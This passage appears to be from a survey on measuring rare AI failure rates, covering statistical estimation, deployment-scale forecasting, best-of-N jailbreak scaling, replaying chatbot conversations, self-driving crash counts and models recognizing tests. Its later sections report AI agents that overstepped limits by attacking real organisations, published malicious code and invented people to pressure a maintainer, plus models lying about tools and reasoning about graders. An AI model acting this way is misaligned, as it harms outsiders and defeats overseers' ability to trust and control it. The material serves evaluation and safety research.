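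They tested the method on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. For events in which particular tokens appear in the text, with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, counting training. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples from a trained proposal gave estimates that were typically within a factor of 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

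Real failures may lack such a convenient surrogate. Yang and colleagues discuss an AI agent that deletes important data, where the surrogate could reward any delete command. Rewarding harmless deletions would only waste samples. But the agent might also be able to destroy data by overwriting files. The surrogate wouldn't reward the copy for this, so the estimate may miss those failures.

### Extrapolating from a blend of two models

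A tester can also measure the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, do this with Qwen 3 4B and a variant that refuses less often. They interpolate between the two models' logits (not their weights) at every token. A parameter *α* sets the blend, from 0 for the less safe variant to 1 for the original. They observe that the logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly linearly as *α* rises, as long as the rate is below 50%.

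Suppose the failure rate is 40% at *α* = 0.5, 8% at 0.6 and 1.6% at 0.7. It falls fivefold at each step, so three more steps give about 1.3 in 10,000 for the original model at *α* = 1. If the rate fell only threefold at each of those last steps, the true answer would be 5.9 in 10,000, almost five times as high. The measurements up to 0.7 would be the same in both cases. Pernice and Aranguri say the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

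They report needing up to 30 times fewer rollouts than plain sampling, but that figure is for ranking prompts, not estimating rates. They took prompts for which Qwen 3 4B never complied in 100 tries and measured how well each method ranked those where it complied at least once in 100,000 tries above those where it never did. A method that overestimated every rate a thousandfold would score as well as an accurate one. Their method also beat importance sampling, but that comparison used the less safe variant itself as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues recommend.

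Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, check the rates in coding models that have had extra training to avoid a particular mistake, such as comparing two secret codes in a way that can leak information through its running time. The training changed the model's token probabilities. Reversing that change and then going further in the reverse direction makes the mistake common.

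Reichherzer and colleagues need only one batch of judged samples. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its slope depends on how quickly those probabilities change. They prove that the slope of the log failure rate equals the average slope of the log-probabilities of the failing answers, which they can calculate from the batch. To choose the amount of amplification, they measure how far the model's text has drifted from normal, which requires no judge.

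In one example, 124 of 1,024 answers from the amplified model failed, or 12%. That model was 5.5 units from the trained one, where one unit is the size of the original change. With a slope of 1.5 per unit (a made-up figure), the extrapolated rate would be 0.12 · e^(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000. If the slope were 10% smaller, the rate would be 2.3 times as high.

Across 41 test cases, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of rates that Reichherzer and colleagues had measured directly. The method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000 with up to roughly 1,000 judged samples. They also applied importance weights to the same batch, which were more accurate than extrapolation for short pieces of code that can fail in only one way. For longer functions with several kinds of failure, amplification didn't always produce every kind, and the weighted estimates sometimes had large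 errors that extrapolation avoided.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

All of these methods estimate how often the judge reports a failure. If the model fails with probability *p*, and the judge catches a share *s* of the failures and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless answers, the expected reading is

*p* · *s* + (1 − *p*) · *f*.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags one harmless answer in 10,000. In a million answers, the judge will flag about one real failure and 100 false alarms. The estimated rate is then about 1.01 in 10,000, roughly 100 times too high, and more samples make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

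Importance sampling can hide the error caused by a judge's false alarms. Suppose half of the samples from the proposal distribution are real failures with tiny weights, and half are ordinary answers with a weight of about 2. In a test of 1,000 samples, the judge has a 95% chance of flagging none of the 500 ordinary answers, and the estimate is then close to the correct value of one in a million. In the other 5% of tests, a single false alarm adds 2/1,000 and makes the estimate about 2,000 times too high. The average estimate over many tests is again about one in 10,000.

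Subtracting the false-alarm rate is hardly practical. A tester would have to run the judge on about 100 million answers known to be harmless to measure a rate of one in 10,000 to within 1%, and the remaining uncertainty would still be as large as the failure probability. Checking the flagged answers by hand is much easier, since plain sampling flags only about 101 in a million. With importance sampling, the reviewer should start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights. A second automatic judge also helps, if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

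The result from 10,000 repeated samples is also sensitive to false alarms, because a single one is enough to count a request as answered harmfully. If a judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would count 63% of requests this way even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge that Angell and colleagues used was probably better than that, since it flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. If its false-alarm rate is the same for every request, that rate is at most about 2 in 100,000. False alarms at this rate could explain only a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, provided the judge is equally accurate on the two models' refusals. But they would far outnumber real harmful answers that occur once in 10 million samples.

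Reviewing the flagged answers doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't recognize. Reichherzer and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their secret-code example, because a program can check the code for a specific mistake. Whether an answer is harmful is often less clear. In one example from Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's answer includes a warning that forging identity documents is illegal, followed by general steps for doing it. The judge graded the answer 0.75, exactly at the threshold, so a slightly stricter grade would have made it count as a success instead of a failure.

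## Forecasting failures at deployment scale from small tests

Even a perfect estimate of how often one prompt produces a harmful answer applies only to that prompt. A deployed chatbot answers billions of different prompts, and a test of 1,000 will almost certainly miss the most dangerous ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to use the riskiest prompts in the test to predict how dangerous the missed ones are.

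### Extending a line through the ten riskiest queries

The method starts from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query once. It then works as follows:

1. Draw *m* queries from the distribution expected in use and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
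3. Treat the highest score as the one that about one query in *m* reaches, the second highest as the one that two in *m* reach, and so on.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score there back to a probability.

On this plot, a straight line means that −log *p* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Then −log₁₀ *p* has fallen from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its value. Two more steps bring it to 2.25 and 1.69, so the forecast is about 0.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000. The double logarithm keeps every forecast below 100%.

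The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. Its central theorem is that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. In the Gumbel type, each time the score rises by a fixed amount, the number of queries scoring above it falls by the same factor, which produces the straight line.

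The theorem doesn't determine which type applies to a given model's scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type by analogy with training. A language model's average loss, which is also a negative log-probability, falls as a power law as developers use more computation. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also a kind of optimization, so they expected a similar pattern. This analogy doesn't prove that the Gumbel type applies, so the case for the line depends on experiments.

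### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries in use. In the example, it is about 2% for 100,000 queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Reading the same line in the other direction, about one query in 6.6 million exceeds 10%.
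- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of *n* queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once.

Only aggregate risk follows directly from the failure probability *P*. Averaged over possible sets of *n* queries, it equals 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, so it can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is also one in 100,000, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

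Small errors in the test can affect the measures very differently. The table shows how the forecasts in the example change if the riskiest query in 1,000 is half or twice as likely to produce the behaviour.

| Riskiest query in 1,000 | Forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 | Forecast share of queries above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.6% | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1 in 6.6 million |
| 0.2% | 6% | 1 in 330,000 |

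### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts and checked the forecasts against up to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the probability that the model writes a fixed sentence containing a relevant fact, because computing this takes only one pass through the model.

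A second set of experiments varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The target behaviour was choosing a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as an answer in which the model resists a shutdown.

The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the test scores. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

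| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous substances, behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers, behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The line did better throughout, but its average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For the dangerous substances, 72% of its forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more. The line underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who relies on them may release an unsafe model.

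Much of the error comes from which queries the test happens to include. When Jones and colleagues averaged the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many test sets, the error fell from 0.8 to 0.4. Using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 also reduced the typical error for worst-query risk from about a factor of 100 to about a factor of 20.

The fixed sentence is a weak proxy for harm because a model can reveal the same fact in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, sampling 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Assuming that the riskiest query in deployment would be no worse than the riskiest in the test gave an error of about a factor of three.

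The line correctly predicted 75% of the cases where the worst-query risk passed 50% only in the larger set. But these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries, and a few hundred samples can't measure an elicitation probability far below 1%. More efficient estimates for each query, such as those of Angell and colleagues, would let testers base forecasts on much rarer failures.

Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide which of two models should write queries for red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. With a fixed budget, a tester can generate many queries with a cheap model or fewer with a better, more expensive one. Choosing by forecast was right about which option would find the riskier query in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the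 forecasts were right 79% of the time.

Jones and colleagues leave error ranges for all of these forecasts to future work, so nobody can yet check whether the forecasts are calibrated.

### What can bend the line

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) independently checked the forecast of worst-query risk and worked out where its errors come from.

One source of forecast error is the small number of points. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest of 1,000 scores, but in about one test in ten, the query with that score is really a one-in-10,000 query that happened to turn up early. Schwarzer and Niekum show that these cases make the line too steep on average, so forecasts based on ten points tend to be too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. A different rule for assigning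 rarities to the scores removes the bias but not the random scatter.

The true curve may also not be straight. The forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a separate cluster of failures. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing no such query, and the line through the other queries still predicts 2% for the riskiest query in 100,000. In deployment, about five of those 100,000 queries would use the trick. The test results can't reveal this error, just as importance sampling results can't reveal a region of failure that the proposal misses.

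Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050. Nearly all of Jones and colleagues' queries about a substance came from one instruction to one model, so they were probably much more alike than prompts from many different people.

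Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Even a tiny difference between the distributions can matter. A new jailbreak that accounts for one prompt in a million barely changes the overall mix, but it appears about 1,000 times in a billion prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough.

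The reliability of a forecast also depends on how far it extrapolates. Jones and colleagues never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, since this requires only a somewhat longer line on a logarithmic plot. But ChatGPT receives 3 billion messages in a day, which is 3 million times the size of a 1,000-query test, and each further tenfold increase can bring in another kind of query that the test missed.

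Schwarzer and Niekum make the forecast more accurate by changing the model. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, and fine-tune the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of about three.

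A model can also become more predictable by becoming more likely to fail. In one run without safeguards, the forecast error fell, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the training therefore ignores any change that would improve the forecast by raising a query's risk. The training also needs scores for a deployment-sized set of queries, so it saves effort only if the developer will need many forecasts later.

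### Repeated attempts at the same requests

Another kind of forecast keeps the requests fixed and increases the number of attempts. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent models 159 harmful requests over and over with small random changes, and counted a request as broken once any attempt had produced a harmful answer. The share of broken requests, *s*, roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts *N*:

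−ln *s* = *a* · *N*^(−*b*)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of broken requests was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. A power law through these two points gives 93% after a million. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the share after 10,000. For text prompts, the average error was 4.4 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final share.

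The power law is surprising at first. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests follow this pattern and showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. For example, if *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average chance that all *N* attempts fail is 1/(*N* + 1). After 99 attempts, 1% of requests have still not succeeded, and nearly all of these have a very small *p*.

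Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law with exponent *b* appears if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), and that under mild conditions it appears only if this holds. This explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had found, in which the attack succeeded on Llama 3 8B faster than any power law would predict. The attack broke every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the curve.

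These forecasts therefore depend on the hardest requests, while Jones and colleagues' line depends on the queries that work best. An accurate forecast of one kind is little evidence about the other.

The explanation also suggests that testers can forecast better by estimating the distribution of *p* across requests and calculating the curve from it, instead of fitting a line to the averages. Schaeffer and colleagues reduced their relative error about tenfold this way on artificial data with a known exponent. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the approach and spends more of the attempts on the hardest problems. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that *p* follows a beta distribution, which makes one of the distribution's two parameters the exponent.

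All of these methods rely on a guess about the shape of the distribution of *p* near zero. If a request produces no failures in 1,000 attempts, its *p* could be one in 10,000 or one in a billion, and the forecast for a million attempts depends heavily on which it is.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that *p* is approximately log-normal across requests, contrary to the usual guess. In Biroli's model, there are fewer extremely hard requests than a power law needs, so the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts and a fixed power law underestimates the attacker's success. This would fit the low forecasts that Hughes and colleagues saw. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations of each prompt and used it to predict the results for 10,000, in experiments on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

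Biroli also offers an explanation for reports that the power law eventually turns into an exponential. A benchmark has a limited number of requests, and once only the hardest is left, the curve follows the exponential for that single request. A forecast fitted to this part of the curve would overstate the attack's success on a larger set of requests, which would probably include harder ones.

### Forecasting, searching or sampling

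A developer could instead use an optimizer to search for the worst query directly. Jones and colleagues argue that this can either overstate or understate the risk at deployment. The optimizer may find a prompt so strange that no user would send it, or it may miss a common failure because it searched the wrong kind of input or got stuck in a local optimum. They add that forecasts also make assumptions, and recommend weighing the two kinds of evidence against each other.

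The first half of the argument applies to ordinary users but not to attackers, who can run the same optimizer and send whatever it finds. Schwarzer and Niekum built their password game around such attacks. Prompts produced by an optimizer made up 0.32% of the queries, so a test of 44 queries usually contained none and the forecast was too low. A developer who had run the optimizer would have known about these prompts.

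Forecasting can work without causing any failures. This is an advantage because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. Jones and colleagues also suggest continuing the measurements after release, when real queries replace the assumed distribution. The highest elicitation probability so far would then show how close the model has come to a failure.

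Angell and colleagues predicted worst-query risk without fitting a line. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of test queries with a harmful-answer probability of at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is 1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ. They randomly divided 7,725 reworded requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), and the predictions matched the results well. This was a fairly easy task, because the deployment set was only a little over twice as large as the test set and rewordings of the same request could land in both. The formula also assigns zero probability to any query riskier than the riskiest one tested, so it can't replace extrapolation when the deployment is much larger.

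Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid extrapolation by applying splitting to prompts. They randomly make small changes to a list of normally distributed numbers and convert each new list into a string of tokens, using another language model's internal representation of its vocabulary. They score each response by its length or repetitiveness and raise the score threshold in stages. The method needs only a model's responses, so they could also apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It can produce an estimate from as few as 200 responses.

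The resulting probability applies to these artificial prompts, and it varied substantially when Eshra and colleagues generated them with a different model. They recommend using the probabilities to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against using them to estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

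## What failures counted in deployed systems show

Counting failures in actual use avoids having to choose an input distribution, because users and traffic supply the inputs. It is the only direct measurement of how often a policy fails in practice. It is still plain Monte Carlo sampling, so estimating the rate of a rare failure takes an enormous amount of use.

### The 275-million-mile calculation

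In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The human rate in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* quotes the same figure from the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

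A fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Measuring a modest improvement takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would average about 55 deaths, and a fleet 20% safer would average about 44. A count of 44 has a random error of about 6.6, so a difference of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. The paper criticizes such calculations for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

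### What driverless taxis have recorded

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 220 million of the 275 million miles by the end of March 2026, in five metropolitan areas (Waymo, 2026). The table includes every crash that involved one of these cars, whoever was at fault. The crash counts are calculated from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from applying the Poisson distribution to those counts, with the human rate treated as exact.

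| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82–99% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle on surface streets in the same areas, including drunk and tired drivers. Waymo weights the human rate toward the districts where its own cars drive most, but it lacks the data to match the time of day. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would fall to about 73%.

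Deaths remain unsettled. Waymo's headline figures combine them with serious injuries, and at the national rate in the RAND calculation, human drivers would average only 2.4 deaths over this distance. A fleet no safer than that would have a 9% chance of causing none. (The national rate is a rough guide here, because it includes highways and Waymo's comparison leaves them out.)

Some of the smaller comparisons are also weak. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have been in 206 intersection crashes with an airbag deployment, but they were in 11. For head-on crashes, the expected number was 11 and the actual number was 8, too close to show a difference. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but its cars had driven only 5.4 million miles there. Human drivers would average 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have a 29% chance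 of having none.

Counts of common injuries are an unreliable basis for estimating rare, severe ones. In Waymo's figures, human drivers have about one serious crash for every 17 injury crashes. Applying that ratio to Waymo's 156 injury crashes gives about nine serious ones, three times as many as occurred. The ratio overestimated serious crashes here, but it would underestimate them for a car that avoided minor collisions and occasionally failed to detect a pedestrian while moving fast.

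The road record needs no model of other drivers, unlike a simulated driving test, but it applies only to the kinds of roads where the cars have driven. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Waymo says its cities get no significant snow, so we can't tell from the record how the cars would do in a snowy city.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

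Chatbot developers can use deployment records to predict failures before they release a model. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay real ChatGPT conversations:

1. Pick user messages at random from conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
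3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a judge model grade each response for every known kind. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model.

The method assumes people will talk to the new model much as they talked to the old one. Unlike forecasts based on extreme value theory, it doesn't extrapolate to inputs riskier than those in its sample.

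Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and compared them with the rates in about 700,000 real conversations. The table shows some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | Forecast | Observed | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
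| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Support for extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |

(Calculator hacking means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web.)

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across forecasts for several models. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Williams and colleagues showed this by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced the observed rates but sometimes didn't. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with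 a perfect replay environment.

They registered forecasts before the release, then improved the software and replaced the forecasts after the release, without having looked at the outcomes. Overall, the new forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replaying was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse.

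Replaying did better than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasizes this result, but selecting those behaviours favours replaying, because assuming no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for all of them. A developer also can't know beforehand which behaviours will change that much. A fairer argument for replaying is that it can predict the direction of a change, which assuming no change can't. Across three releases, it got the direction right for 84% of changes of at least a factor of 1.5, and for 20 of 27 changes of any size in disallowed content.

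The close match for lying about tools also doesn't prove that the judge is accurate, because the same judge graded both sets of responses. If it missed half of the lies in each set, both rates would be half their true values and would still match.

Even so, replayed conversations are a much better guide to real failure rates than prompts chosen for their difficulty. On one set of prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models, GPT-5.4 produced hateful content 5.7% of the time, almost 150 times its rate in ordinary conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average traffic.

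Outside testers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also replayed public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.4, which is small enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, though larger than the 1.75 for recent private conversations.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has defined yet. Williams and colleagues assume that their automated audit detects any new kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. If it finds none, that rules out only kinds more common than about one in 35,000. In a service with 3 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur about 86,000 times a day. They suggest finding rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for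 the oversampling. This is importance sampling, so it again has the problem that the proposal distribution can miss regions where failures occur.

### When a model recognizes the test

A test estimate also assumes that the policy behaves the same way under test as in use. A robot controller can respond to being tested only if the test changes what its sensors pick up, but a language model can often infer from the wording of a prompt that it is being tested.

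Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also had a monitor check the model's written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee its behaviour.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
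| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other aims) | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 29% |

The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. Recognizing a test distorts the estimate only if the model then behaves differently. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

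Tests can greatly underestimate a model's failure rate if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 prompts that it classifies as real and on none that it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 99% of test prompts, its measured failure rate is one in 100,000. If it also misclassifies 5% of real prompts as tests, its true failure rate in use is 95 in 100,000. Reweighting the test results wouldn't help much, because the model classifies so few test prompts as real.

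Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues, and the first two rows of the table are good evidence of that for GPT-5.2. But those rows are averages, so a model that misbehaves once in a million conversations could still be reacting to a rare detail that the replay gets wrong. Later models may also notice clues that GPT-5.2 misses.

The problem is harder for agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Testers can't let an unreleased agent act on live systems during a replay, since it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. So Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When they asked a model to pick the real run out of a pair, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator the original run, the matching code and records of past tool responses, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what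 guessing would produce.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, they did have access, and in six runs they broke into the real systems of three organisations. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. A tester who knows only that a model recognizes tests therefore can't tell whether the measured failure rate is too low or too high.

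### The attacks found during UK government testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in July 2026 and made it public on August 4. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of two simulated computer networks that AI agents had to break into. Nobody was searching for attacks on outsiders, and AISI noticed them only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

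AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so these are counts of attempted harm.

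Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% range of about 10% to 36% for Mythos 5, but the real uncertainty is wider because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

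The 21% is also a poor guide to ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and it is unsure how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real, but apparently still took the developers to be part of the exercise.

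Milder misconduct was already well known. A week before the discovery, AISI had published the share of test runs in which models tried to cheat by taking forbidden or out-of-scope actions. The share was 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). These rates did not directly measure how often cheating would extend to deceiving strangers.

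Later results show that such rates depend strongly on the test. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be correct, since the two sets of tests put the model in different situations.

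### Failures that no count includes

A count covers only the failures that somebody noticed. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April 2026, but it found them in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which is best read as a lower limit on the failure rate. In a later, wider scan, Anthropic listed four incidents instead of three and found no others as severe.

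Some records are also easier to check than others. American regulators require Waymo to report its crashes, and anyone can recount them from public data. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so outsiders can't check OpenAI's failure rates. Those rates also exclude business customers, software built on OpenAI's models, conversations with attached files and users who don't share their data. Outsiders can't tell whether failures are more common in these excluded uses.

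Models also change so quickly that by the time a developer has enough data to measure a failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations, people may be using a different model. The GPT-5.1 conversations in OpenAI's study span only four weeks. The rate of a typical misbehaviour also varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next, perhaps because OpenAI kept adjusting the model's standing instructions.

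Waiting to count failures is unacceptable for harms that must not happen even once, and a clean record is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true failure rate after *n* clean uses is as high as the 3/*n* bound allows, the next *n* uses have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. OpenAI says in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its own tests doesn't establish reliability across settings. In Muncaster's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre commented on the AISI incident and called for real-time oversight, because detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough.

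## What red-teaming of frontier models measures

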